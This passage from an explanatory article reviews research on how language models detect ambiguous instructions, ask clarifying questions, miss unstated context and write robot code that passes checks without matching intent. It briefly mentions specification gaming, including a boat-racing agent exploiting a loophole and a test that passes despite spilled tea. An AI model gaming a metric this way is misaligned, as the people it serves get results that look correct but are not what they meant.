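People can leave such matters open for a while, but a program has to contain a value before it runs. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that has to "remove duplicate occurrences" from a list. Given 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, one reasonable program returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another returns 1, 3, 5, because it drops every number that occurs twice. Both run without an error. If the model doesn't ask which result is wanted, its code includes a choice that the user may not notice, like the `[0]` that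 picks the first cup on the detector's list.

### Asking the model whether the instruction is clear

The simplest way to detect an ambiguous instruction is to ask the model whether it is ambiguous. Yang, Hu and colleagues tested this on 1,304 small Python tasks. A language model wrote four ambiguous versions of each task, and people checked about a quarter of them by hand. The team then showed several models the clear and ambiguous wordings and asked whether each was ambiguous.

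Claude 3.5 flagged 94% to 100% of the ambiguous wordings, depending on the type, but only about half of the wordings it flagged were ambiguous. Each test paired the ambiguous wordings with their clear originals, so a model that flagged everything would have done equally well. The other models also had a precision of around 50%, and they often couldn't locate the problem. On one group of tasks with ambiguous grammar, Claude 3.5 noticed that something was wrong 98% of the time but offered plausible readings only 17% of the time, and a robot can't ask a useful question without those readings.

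A model's confidence in its own answer was no better a signal of ambiguity. In *Identifying & Interactively Refining Ambiguous User Goals for Data Visualization Code Generation*, İnan, Sicilia and colleagues (2025) compared automatic scores with people's labels for 155 plot requests. The model's rating of its own uncertainty scored 0.42, where guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect match 1. Its rating of the request's ambiguity, made with a list of types to look for, scored 0.58. These models are now old, and newer ones may judge better.

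### Comparing several programs

Another method compares the programs instead. The model writes, say, ten programs for the same instruction, and the system runs them all on the same inputs and asks the user a question if the outputs differ. If six programs put the cup in the middle of the table and four put it on the shelf, the missing parameter is where the cup should go, and the system can ask the user which place they meant.

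On one set of tasks, Yang, Hu and colleagues found that when instructions were ambiguous, the share of program pairs that behaved differently rose from 14% to 28% for GPT-4, and from 7% to 17% for the open model DeepSeek-V3. They advise developers to treat such differences as a warning sign.

Programs that a model generates from the same instruction can agree even when the instruction is unclear. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and the open model Qwen3-32B each write ten programs per task, then compared the programs' outputs on a set of test inputs. On versions of the Python benchmark MBPP that had been made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, all ten programs gave identical outputs for 50% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model and the version.

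Richter and Papadakis call this semantic collapse. It does no harm when the shared reading is the intended one. But all ten programs shared a wrong reading in 23–55% of the altered tasks, compared with 10–11% of tasks with the original wording. One original task is to find the largest value in a list of whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude always returned the largest number of any kind, but the benchmark's tests required the largest whole number.

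Ten programs are a small sample, which is part of the problem. If a model would choose the intended reading one time in ten, the chance that ten programs all miss it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. When ten programs agree, one can be 95% confident only that other readings make up less than about 26% of what the model would write. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 programs per task, which Richter and Papadakis estimate would cost $391 for the 378 MBPP tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even 300 programs will miss the intended reading if the model never writes a program that follows it.

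The researchers then simulated the whole procedure with GPT-4.1-mini. Whenever the programs disagreed, the system asked a question, and a second language model that had been given the intended behaviour answered it. This repeated until the programs agreed.

| Benchmark version | Correct with no questions | Correct after questions | Correct with the original wording | Wrong, and no question asked |
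|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 36.4% | 51.3% | 75.8% | 23.0% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 32.7% | 51.3% | 75.8% | 32.3% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 11.2% | 13.8% | 75.8% | 49.7% |
| HumanEval, underspecified | 71.4% | 82.9% | 84.1% | 11.0% |
| LiveCodeBench, underspecified | 25.2% | 26.4% | 28.1% | 31.9% |

Asking questions helped on most versions, but the system never asked any on many tasks. The LiveCodeBench figure mostly reflects hard problems, since rewording those tasks barely changed how often the programs gave the same wrong answer. Some of the system's questions were irrelevant. For example, if two wrong programs differ only in how they treat an empty list, the system asks about empty lists.

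Some of these "wrong" readings are what a sensible person would have chosen. One ambiguous task written by Yang, Hu and colleagues asks for the product of a number's digits. For 3526, nearly everyone would answer 180, but the tests accept only 15, because the original task was to multiply only the odd digits. No listener could have guessed that, and few would have thought to ask. These benchmarks therefore overstate how badly the models read instructions, but the speaker still gets the wrong program with no sign that anything is wrong. Disagreement among a model's programs is a good reason to ask the speaker a question, but agreement shows only that the model consistently chooses the same reading.

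### KnowNo's threshold

A third approach uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to its options. The raw probabilities can't be trusted, so KnowNo, a method from *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), first checks them against cases with known answers, using a statistical technique called conformal prediction.

KnowNo has the language model write four possible next steps and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". It then asks the model, as a multiple-choice question, which option is right, and records the probability the model gives each letter.

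Suppose the designers have 19 calibration cases, each with an instruction, a scene and the correct step, and will accept a 20% error rate.

1. For each case, they compute a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct step. A high score means the model thought the right answer unlikely.
2. They sort the 19 scores and take the one in position (19 + 1) × 0.8 = 16, counting from the smallest. Say it is 0.7.
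3. From then on, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.
4. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks.

For the cup, the probabilities might be:

| Option | Probability | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| White cup to the middle of the table | 0.45 | yes |
| White cup to the shelf | 0.35 | yes |
| Blue cup to the middle of the table | 0.15 | no |
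| Blue cup to the shelf | 0.04 | no |
| An option not listed here | 0.01 | no |

Two options are left, so the robot asks whether the white cup should go to the middle of the table or to the shelf. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.12 for the first two, it would have gone ahead without asking.

If the new case comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 20 places when all 20 scores are sorted. It therefore falls at or below the threshold, the 16th smallest of the old scores, at least 16 times out of 20. Whenever it does, the correct option stays on the list. This guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, but a worse model leaves more options on the list and makes the robot ask more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last two letters, the method still reached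 its target, but the share of tasks needing help rose from 67% to 86%.

### What the guarantee covers

The 80% is an average over many possible sets of calibration cases and many new instructions. With only 19 cases, the true rate for one set could easily be 70% or 90%. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 cases and set a stricter threshold, so that the target rate holds for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn. Labelling the 400 cases took them 1.5 to 4 hours.

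The average also doesn't show how the robot performs on any one kind of instruction. If a fifth of a household's instructions were about safety, the robot could get all the safety instructions wrong without asking and still meet its 80% target.

The guarantee further assumes that:

- new instructions and scenes resemble the calibration cases
- the text given to the model describes the objects correctly
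- the robot can carry out the chosen step
- the person answers truthfully

Ren and colleagues tested the method on real robots. In an office kitchen, with a target of 85%, the robot settled on a right plan in 87% of tasks and completed 76%. Most of the difference presumably comes from failures to carry out correct plans. In another test, an arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, with a target of 75%. It completed 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. But to reach 74%, it asked for help at 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the trials.

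Later work has mostly tried to reduce the number of questions. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) attributes the excess to overconfidence. If a model is often sure of a wrong option and gives the correct one a probability of only 0.03, the 16th score might be 0.97. The robot would then keep almost every option and ask about everything. Its system combines several simpler estimates from a vision-language model, which reduced the requests for help. *CoFineLLM* (2025) describes training a robot planner further so that fewer options pass the threshold, which also reduced the requests.

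Ivanova and colleagues compared KnowNo with two other conformal methods on 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions. In one pair, the robot is told to pour coffee into "a ceramic mug" or "a mug", and the second instruction is ambiguous because the kitchen also has a glass mug. All the methods performed poorly, and the researchers concluded that the probabilities a model assigns to its words are probably a poor measure of its uncertainty. The tests used only text descriptions, and the strongest model tested was GPT-4.

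### How much a question is worth

Clarifying an instruction helps a great deal when the original leaves out enough. For *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) made 2,250 unclear versions of 750 programming tasks by removing the goal, removing a requirement or replacing a precise term with a loose one. GPT-4o passed the tests 8.9% of the time when it wrote code straight from the unclear version, and 89.0% of the time once the missing information had been supplied. The difference is this large partly because some unclear versions give almost no indication of what the code should do, such as "I have a list of integers. Write a function to process them."

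The team also tested whether 11 coding agents would ask for missing requirements. The team told them to ask questions and not to guess. A script played the user and answered any question that matched a missing requirement. Within five turns, the best agent, GPT5-Coder, recovered 95% of the missing requirements and Claude Opus 4.1 recovered 93%. Aider, an editing tool running on GPT-5, recovered 40%. The best agents could therefore ask good questions by 2025 when told to, but the experiment didn't test whether they would do so without being told.

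İnan and colleagues found 57% of 155 plotting tasks ambiguous, although the tasks came from a benchmark whose designers had tried to make them unambiguous. Most of the ambiguous tasks left out a detail, such as where the legend should go. Others relied on a default, such as a request to keep a plot blue when the plotting library uses blue anyway.

The team then had two copies of GPT-4o talk to each other, one as director and one as coder. The director could see the finished plot or its code, and the coder had to reproduce the plot from the conversation.

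| Condition | Correct programs |
|---|---|
| No conversation | 68.4% |
| Cooperative coder, director sees the code | 79.4% |
| Cooperative coder, director sees the picture | 75.2% |
| Inquisitive coder, director sees the code | 66.3% |
| Inquisitive coder, director sees the picture | 64.6% |
| Rewritten request with the ambiguity removed | 87.7% |

The cooperative coder tried to work out what the director had in mind and respond to that. The inquisitive coder had to find a question implied in the request and answer it, which is closer to guessing than asking. That may be why it did worse than having no conversation. The picture condition is the fairer test, since a director who can see the code might pass it on. It is also closer to the situation at the kitchen table, where the speaker can picture the result but not the program.

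### From Python functions to robots

The results on disagreement, semantic collapse and conversations all come from ordinary programming, mostly short Python functions with hidden tests. A robot's policy code is also Python that a language model writes from English, so the same failure very likely occurs there. Ten programs for placing a cup could all put it in the middle of the table because the same model wrote them. The percentages don't apply to robot code, because most of the instructions were deliberately made unclear using language models, and the newest models tested date from 2025.

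Comparing programs is also harder in robotics. The outputs of two sorting functions can be checked for an exact match, but two programs for placing a cup will nearly always put it in slightly different spots. Somebody has to decide whether a difference of three centimetres counts as a disagreement, which brings back the vagueness the comparison was supposed to detect. The comparison also requires a simulator that includes the actual table with the laptop on it.

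A robot can resolve some ambiguities by looking. If its camera shows only one cup, it doesn't need to ask which one "the cup" means. But looking can't settle which of two cups the speaker meant, or how much risk the speaker will accept.

### When a guess serves the speaker better

Clarifying questions take the speaker's time and attention, and people seldom ask them. Ivanova and colleagues cite an estimate that clarifications make up about 4% of spontaneous conversation and 11% of exchanges in which one person follows another's instructions. KnowNo's robots asked far more often, though the researchers had chosen scenes with plenty to ask about.

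Whether the robot should ask depends on how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do. Suppose the robot is 80% sure where the cup should go and a question takes the speaker five seconds. If the cup is empty and a mistake takes ten seconds to fix, guessing wastes two seconds on average, so the robot should guess. If the cup is full and a mistake means an hour spent dealing with a soaked laptop, guessing wastes twelve minutes on average, and asking would be worthwhile even if the chance of a mistake were as low as one in 700. KnowNo applies the same threshold in both cases, although Ivanova and colleagues mention a 2024 refinement that takes risk into account.

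Ivanova and colleagues sort their kitchen instructions by whether a good robot should ask about them. It should always ask about personal preferences, such as which mug to use, because they vary too much to guess. It should seldom ask about common sense. People don't want a robot to ask whether to wash the vegetables for a salad, and anyone who prefers them unwashed can be expected to say so. Obvious questions are more acceptable when they concern safety, so the robot should probably ask before moving a full cup but move an empty one without asking.

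Benchmarks that reward clarifying questions can penalize a model for making a reasonable assumption. In an example from *ClarEval*, the instruction is to "organize" a list of items by their ID. GPT5-Coder passed by asking whether this meant sorting and, if so, in which order. CodeLlama, an older model, failed because it sorted the list in ascending order without asking. But the original instruction didn't give an order either, and most people would expect ascending order.

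Asking several questions at once also saves the user effort. GPT5-Coder usually asked its questions in one message and needed 1.5 turns on average to recover a requirement. Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model, needed 2.4 because it often identified the next missing requirement only after the user had supplied the last one. *Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (2026) trains a coding model with a limit on how many questions it can ask. On each turn, the model must either ask a question or submit its program.

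Asking questions also makes users wait. In *Curiosity by Design*, Darji and Lutellier (2025) built a small coding assistant that asks about unclear requests before answering them. In about 80% of comparisons, ten students preferred its answers to those of an assistant that never asked questions. But each round of questions took an average of 133 seconds to generate on modest hardware. The users' replies to the questions were also written by a language model.

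The robot can also guess and announce its guess. If it says "I'll put the white cup in the middle of the table" before moving, the speaker can quickly object or ignore it. Yang, Hu and colleagues similarly recommend having a model that writes code list its assumptions before anyone uses the program. This only catches assumptions that the model identifies as such.

In *ACE-CaP-0* (2026), a coding agent that is developing a robot policy can ask a person for a demonstration, and the person guides the robot's arms through the task by hand. This helps with vague instructions, because someone who can't say how many centimetres are safe can still show where the cup should go. This help is no longer available once the policy is frozen. If a second cup appears on the table the next day, the robot will stop and ask which one to move only if the model included code for that case.

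## Unstated context

A model asks a clarifying question only when something prompts it to. In "Move the cup somewhere safer", a model can notice that "somewhere" doesn't specify a location. But nothing in the sentence indicates that the cup is full of hot tea. The speaker poured the tea a minute ago and assumes that the cup has to stay level.

Unstated context is information that speakers rely on but leave out because it seems obvious to them. Ambiguity is easier to catch, because a system can compare the possible readings and ask the speaker to choose. "Move the cup to the shelf" has one reading whether the cup is full or empty. Ten programs generated from it could all agree, and KnowNo could narrow its options to one, so the robot would not ask for clarification and could spill tea on a laptop.

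A language model can learn from many examples in its training text that liquid runs out of a tilted cup, but not whether a particular cup has liquid in it. That fact has to come from the speaker, the camera or the text the model receives. It can be lost if the speaker leaves it out, if engineers describe the scene in a format that can't include it, or if the model fails to use something it was told earlier in a long conversation.

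### How much models fill in

Language models fill in much of what people leave unsaid. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much, using the kind of prompts that software developers write once and reuse, such as instructions for a travel assistant. A developer may not think to have the assistant mention visas, even though a traveller without one could be turned back at the border.

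The team drew up 20 requirements each for explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Some requirements came from prompts already in use. GPT-4o proposed others by imagining what could go wrong or by reading smaller models' answers. The team kept a requirement if at least one of three people judged it important. Each test prompt stated only ten of the 20, and automatic checkers tested the answers against all 20.

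The models were GPT-4o, OpenAI's o3-mini and the open model Llama 3.3. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time, which counted as guessing it. The models guessed 70.7% of requirements about format, such as starting with a summary. They guessed only 22.9% of conditional requirements, such as warning about the weather, which apply only in some situations. For a robot, "Keep the cup level if it is full" is a conditional requirement.

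The guesses were also unstable. When the team changed which other requirements a prompt stated, performance on unstated requirements varied more than twice as much as performance on stated ones. When the prompt didn't ask for skimmable text, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce it than the May version. A household robot could similarly stop keeping cups level after an update if its instructions didn't mention it.

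Stating every requirement didn't solve the problem. The models followed a single stated requirement 98.7% of the time, but when one prompt stated 19, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them on average and Llama 79.7%. Newer models can probably follow longer lists. The team also wrote a search program to choose which requirements to state. It raised accuracy by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%, largely because it could drop requirements the model met anyway. Developers seem to choose less well, since the models met about 65% of the requirements taken from developers' own prompts without being told them.

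These figures cover only requirements that somebody listed, and lost context is by definition what the speaker didn't think of. But people could recognise an important requirement when GPT-4o proposed it, which is another reason for a robot to state its assumptions before it moves.

### What the engineer's description leaves out

A prompt that lists the objects on the table as "cup, laptop, spoon" leaves out the tea, even if the tea is visible in the camera image. Engineers can also leave out facts about the software. For example, reward programs wrongly treated MiniGrid's action numbers as directions because the prompt hadn't explained them.

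Programmers have tried to fix this for coding agents with context files, usually named AGENTS.md, which the agent receives at the start of every session. These files typically describe how a project's code is organised, how to run its tests and which conventions to follow. More than 60,000 public projects have one.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether these files help. They collected 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written a context file, and 300 tasks from popular projects that had none. Four agent-model pairs, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, tried the tasks without a file and with a model-generated one, and also tried the 138 tasks with the developers' own file.

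Files generated by a model lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the popular projects and 2% on the others. Files written by developers raised it by 2.4%. None of these changes was statistically significant. The generated files also raised the cost by 20% or more, and the developers' files by up to 19%.

The agents did follow the instructions. They used a package tool called `uv` 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. But descriptions of the project's layout didn't help them find the relevant files sooner, presumably because they could search the project themselves.

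However, the design gave the files little chance to supply lost context. Many of the original task descriptions were vague or empty, so Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite them with precise specifications. This made the tests fair, but it also put much of what a context file might have added into the task descriptions. The tests also checked only whether the code worked, not whether it followed a project's unwritten customs.

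*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found a similar result with newer models. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 passed 24 of 45 runs without a file, 25 with the whole file in every prompt, and 25 with notes that it could open when needed. Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 30, 29 and 27 of 51 runs in the same three conditions. The experiment was too small to detect a modest benefit. Khatri also examined runs that almost passed. The agents had generally made programming mistakes that no fact in the file would have prevented. In one, the task required renewing a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that tried again after a failure.

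One kind of note did seem useful, a warning in one project's file that its full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the full set an average of 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and the average attempt took 34 minutes instead of 45. Khatri spotted this pattern only afterwards, in five tasks, and Codex showed no such saving. But it makes sense, because the agent couldn't tell from the code how slow the tests were.

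A robot's standing notes would probably help for the same reason when they contain facts the camera can't show, such as that the shelf is loose or a toddler is home on Fridays. They can't cover details that change from day to day, such as whether the cup is full this morning.

### Details that arrive one at a time

Speakers sometimes mention the missing fact well before they give the instruction. Someone says "careful, that's fresh tea", talks about something else, and ten minutes later asks the robot to move the cup. Even a simple reference can depend on the conversation. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (Lindes and Skiker, 2025) gives the example of "the knife", meaning the knife the speaker used in an earlier step.

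Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how well models put such pieces together. They split each of 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks into short messages. One problem asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before he is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages give the numbers, each adding at most one piece of information.

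A small language model played the user and chose which piece of the instruction to reveal next, so it could answer the other model's questions. The tasks were writing Python functions, database queries and commands for other software, solving school maths problems, describing tables and summarising documents. The team ran 15 models ten times on each instruction, for more than 200,000 conversations in all.

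Scores fell by 39% on average when the information arrived in pieces, and every model did worse. GPT-4.1 wrote a correct database query 93% of the time from a complete instruction and 46% of the time from the split one. Rewording wasn't the cause, because the models did nearly as well as with the original when they received all the pieces in a single message. The team also tested two ways of reminding the model, using four of the six tasks:

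| How the information arrived | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, repeating all earlier ones each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per message, then a full recap at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The model did much worse with the recap than in the second row, even though the recap included all the same information. The difference came from the rest of the conversation. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to give a complete answer too early, filling gaps with assumptions, and then built on that answer when the real details came. In the kitchen, a model that had already written a program for an empty cup might patch it badly after learning about the tea, whereas starting fresh would have produced a careful program.

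The test gave models one advantage in the split conversations. They could attempt an answer after every message and received credit for their best one, as Laban and colleagues explain in the 2026 conference version. The simulated user also never changed its mind, though real people often do.

Newer models still have the problem, though less severely. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onwards, and the loss shrank from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same six types of task on five models. On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, while the older GPT-4o lost 19.3 and the open models DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B each lost more than 21.

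The same team tested whether the models' own replies were to blame. They replayed each conversation with the user's messages unchanged, but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". The average score rose only from 55.0 to 57.7, but the effect varied widely by task. Scores rose by 22 points when the model had to write commands for other software, and fell by 13 points when it had to write Python, perhaps because an earlier draft is useful there. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, 303 of 595 failed conversations succeeded after the change, and 195 of 1,329 successful ones failed. Some of these reversals are probably due to chance, because repeated runs didn't always give the same result.

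Replacing the replies also shortened the conversations, which might have helped by itself. To check this, the team repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement was as long as the original. The gain was almost identical, so the content of the model's replies mattered more than their length.

Models can also become less reliable as their input grows. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) found this in 18 models, even on simple tasks, although Chroma sells a database for selecting relevant text and so has an interest in that result. Stronger models may be less affected. *MIRAGE* (2026), which tests whether assistants still use evidence from earlier in a conversation as its state changes, reports that GPT-5 was nearly stable while open models degraded much more.

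It may be safest for a robot to combine everything the speaker has said into one new instruction before the model writes any code. Laban and colleagues similarly recommend that users ask for a summary of their requests and paste it into a new chat. This works only if the summary includes details such as the tea.

### Teaching by example

People can often show their preferences even when they can't list them. TidyBot, a 2023 household robot, relied on this. Its language model turned a few examples of where a person puts things into a general summary of their preferences, and the robot tidied accordingly.

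Suppose somebody puts a full blue cup on the shelf and an empty white one on the table. A model could correctly infer that full cups go on the shelf, but it could equally well infer that blue cups do. If it receives only the objects' names and colours, it can only infer the colour rule. A third example with an empty blue cup would show which rule is right, but the person would have to know that the robot was unsure to think of giving one.

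### Corrections in ordinary words

A person who watches the robot make a mistake learns what context was missing and can usually state it in a sentence. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026) presents ARCHITECT, a system built around such corrections. A coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 writes a program for a physical robot arm, using primitives for seeing, grasping and moving. When the program fails, a person comments on what went wrong. The agent receives the comment and a log of the program's actions, rewrites the program, and saves the lesson as a written skill for later tasks.

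In one case, the arm had to stand a box of pasta on a shelf. The person told it to "keep moving down until the pasta box is touching the shelf" and to let go only then. The obvious program moves the hand to a calculated position and opens it, so an error in the camera's depth estimate can drop the box from too high. The saved skill adds a step in between:

```python
move_ee_to_pose(place_pose)           # go to a point near the shelf
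move_ee_guarded(axis="z", distance=-0.25,
                force_threshold=5.0)  # go down until something pushes back
set_gripper_width(0.085)              # let go
```

The new line of code lowers the hand by up to 25 centimetres and stops when it meets five newtons of resistance, about the weight of half a kilogram. The person supplied the idea of contact, which the program lacked, and the agent chose the numbers. The agent also described the skill as placing any object on any surface of uncertain height, so it could apply to a cup and a table.

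Chen, Jain and colleagues tested ARCHITECT on eight tasks. An expert watched up to five practice runs of each task and offered a correction after each one. The final program then had ten trials. In a second version, a vision-language model wrote the corrections instead. The third system, Code as Policies, received no corrections.

| Task | Code as Policies | Corrected by a model | Corrected by a person |
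|---|---|---|---|
| Banana onto plate | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Block into basket | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Baseball into bucket | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Apple and bread into bowl | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Bread out of a cluttered box | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Close a drawer | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Fold a cloth | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| Uncover a banana and put it on a plate | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Total out of 80 | 14 | 30 | 65 |

The last two columns give the fair comparison, because Code as Policies had no practice. A person's corrections made no difference on the two easiest tasks but made a large difference on most of the others. Chen, Jain and colleagues suggest that people can draw on physical knowledge that a camera image doesn't show. For example, a person might tell the robot to close its gripper slowly because a baseball slips. But the person in this test was an expert, who may have known which corrections the system could use.

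The team also had six participants correct the robot while it stood a cup upright on a table. The robot then had to stand the pasta box on the shelf. With no saved skills, it failed for all six. With the skills saved from each participant's cup session and no further help, it succeeded for four. When participants could also correct the second task, they needed 0.8 corrections on average with the saved skills, compared with 4.7 without.

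The two failures show how a set of corrections can fall short in a new setting. Both participants had given only one correction during the cup task, while everyone who had given two or more succeeded. The system chose grasps erratically, and when it happened to choose a good one for the cup, nobody needed to correct the grasp. The robot then grasped the pasta box badly and had no saved advice about it. With six participants this could be coincidence, but the explanation is plausible because people can correct only the failures they see.

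A saved correction could also apply too widely. Suppose a person says "not on the shelf" because the shelf is wet. If the agent saves the words without the reason, the robot will keep full cups off the shelf even after it dries. ARCHITECT also loads every saved skill into every prompt, so its prompts will grow as it saves more skills, and Yang, Shi and colleagues found that models follow long lists of requirements less reliably.

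A robot also has to make a mistake before a person can correct it, which does little harm with a box of pasta but could do a lot with hot tea beside a laptop. Practising with an empty cup would be safer, but nothing would spill when the cup tilted, so the person watching would see nothing to correct.

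## Checking that the code means what was said

A practice run with an empty cup would also pass most automatic tests, because a test covers only what its writer thought to measure. Suppose somebody writes this one for the cup program:

```python
def task_done(cup, table):
    return (cup.is_on(table)
            and cup.is_upright()
            and distance_to_edge(cup, table) > 0.15)
```

Suppose the robot picks up a full cup, tilts it on the way, spills half the tea on the laptop, and sets the cup down upright 20 centimetres from the edge. The program runs without an error and `task_done` returns `True`, but nobody would call the result safer.

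People who report that generated code "works" may be making any of three claims:

- The code runs.
- The code meets a task metric.
- The code does what the speaker meant.

In the tea example, the code runs and meets the metric but doesn't do what the speaker meant. The metric can also reject a good program. If the robot puts the cup on a high shelf, out of a toddler's reach, `task_done` returns `False` because the cup isn't on the table.

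Code that runs can still have the wrong meaning. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports on models that translate planning tasks into PDDL, a language for describing such tasks to a solver. More than 96% of the output was well formed, but on one benchmark only 25% to 34% had the right meaning. Newer models may do better.

Better learning algorithms don't fix a metric that doesn't measure what was intended. When an agent exploits a loophole, as the boat-racing agent did, DeepMind (2020) blames the task description rather than the algorithm.

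### Why a better test doesn't settle it

There is an argument that no automatic check can fully establish that code does what the speaker meant:

1. A machine can check a program only against a criterion in a form that it can evaluate.
2. Somebody, or some model, has to translate that criterion from the speaker's words.
3. That translation can go wrong in the same ways as the program.

A program that passes the check meets the criterion, but both the program and the criterion may differ from what the speaker meant. Checking the criterion automatically would require another criterion, which would also have to come from words.

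Step 1 has a few exceptions, because some code is wrong whatever the speaker meant. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), which presents a system for translating requirements into logic, scores a formula's meaning separately from whether it parses and whether any behaviour could satisfy it. A formula that no behaviour can satisfy is wrong on any reading. To score the meaning, the evaluation needs a correct formula to compare against.

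Step 2 fails when the criterion exists before anybody gives the instruction. Hearts has a score, for example, and benchmarks have reference answers. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* points out that new domains have no such criterion, and an instruction that refers to "somewhere safer" in a particular kitchen belongs to a new domain.

Most of the dispute is over step 3. The argument shows that a check can be wrong, but a check that catches nine mistakes in ten is still worth having. Three replies give reasons why few mistakes would go uncaught: a short criterion is easier to read than a long program, independent translations seldom share an error, and people can judge a robot's behaviour by watching it.

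### Criteria short enough to read

Temporal logic is the best-developed attempt at a short criterion. It adds a few operators about time to ordinary "and", "or" and "not". In linear temporal logic (LTL), `G` means "always", `F` means "at some point", `X` means "at the next step" and `U` means "until". Two requirements for the cup could be:

```
G (full -> level)      whenever the cup is full, it is level
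F on_shelf             at some point, the cup is on the shelf
```

Existing planners can work out behaviour that satisfies such a formula. *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents Lang2LTL, a system that translates an English command into a formula in three stages. Given a command to go to the store on Main Street, but only after visiting the bank, it first picks out the phrases that name places. It then matches each phrase to an entry in a map database and replaces it with a letter, which leaves "Go to A, but only after visiting B". Finally, it translates this sentence into `F A & (!A U B)`, which means that the robot visits A at some point and doesn't visit A until it has visited B.

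Across 21 cities, the system picked out the right phrases and matched them to the right places, each about 98% of the time. The translation stage was less accurate, especially on kinds of formula missing from its training data. Without retraining, the system got only 49% of the formulas right on another team's set of city commands. A physical robot using the system could follow 52 different commands in two indoor spaces.

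LTL planners guarantee only that the plan satisfies the formula. If the formula misstates the instruction, the robot will reliably do the wrong thing. A guarantee about `G (full -> level)` also depends on correctly detecting whether the cup is full.

A person therefore has to read the formula, and *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) is designed to make this easier. The language model produces the formula and a list that pairs phrases of the sentence with parts of the formula. The user can correct a single pair, and the model then translates the sentence again with the correction in its prompt.

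One test sentence was "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps." The expert who wrote it meant that b must hold now or at the next step, but the tool's formula required b to hold exactly two steps later. The tool turned another sentence, "whenever a holds, b holds as well", into `G(a & b)`, which means that both always hold. The same mistake in the cup formula would require the cup to always be full.

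Five experts supplied 36 sentences that they expected to be hard, at least nine of them ambiguous. The tool, running on Codex, got 16 right on the first attempt and 31 after at most three rounds of corrections. However, the researchers made the corrections themselves and had the experts' intended formulas. The result shows that the tool lets somebody repair a formula they know is wrong, but not that a user would notice the error.

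In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can tell what a formula guarantees. They used signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that can also refer to measured quantities and intervals of time. Each of 62 participants saw a game of capture the flag on a grid, along with a formula that limited what the blue team could do. Participants had to decide whether every plan that fit the formula would win, some such plan could lose, or no plan fit it. They earned money for correct answers.

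Participants were right 45% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three answers. They tended to accept formulas, so they did well on the valid ones and were usually wrong about formulas that allowed the blue team to lose. They were about as confident when wrong as when right. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher but were especially prone to overconfidence. Rewriting the formulas as indented English or as decision trees made no significant difference.

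The formulas contained between 17 and 49 symbols, so the experiment provides little evidence about a criterion as short as `G (full -> level)`, although length within that range didn't significantly affect accuracy. Participants had to imagine every plan that a formula allowed, which is harder than reading it, and the speaker in the kitchen has to do the same. The three conditions in `task_done` are easy to read and reasonable. The danger is that a fourth condition, about the tea, is missing, and a reader who tends to approve what is on the page is unlikely to add it.

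### Four numbers that experts got wrong

Experts can get even a very short criterion wrong. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, to write a reward function of four numbers by hand.

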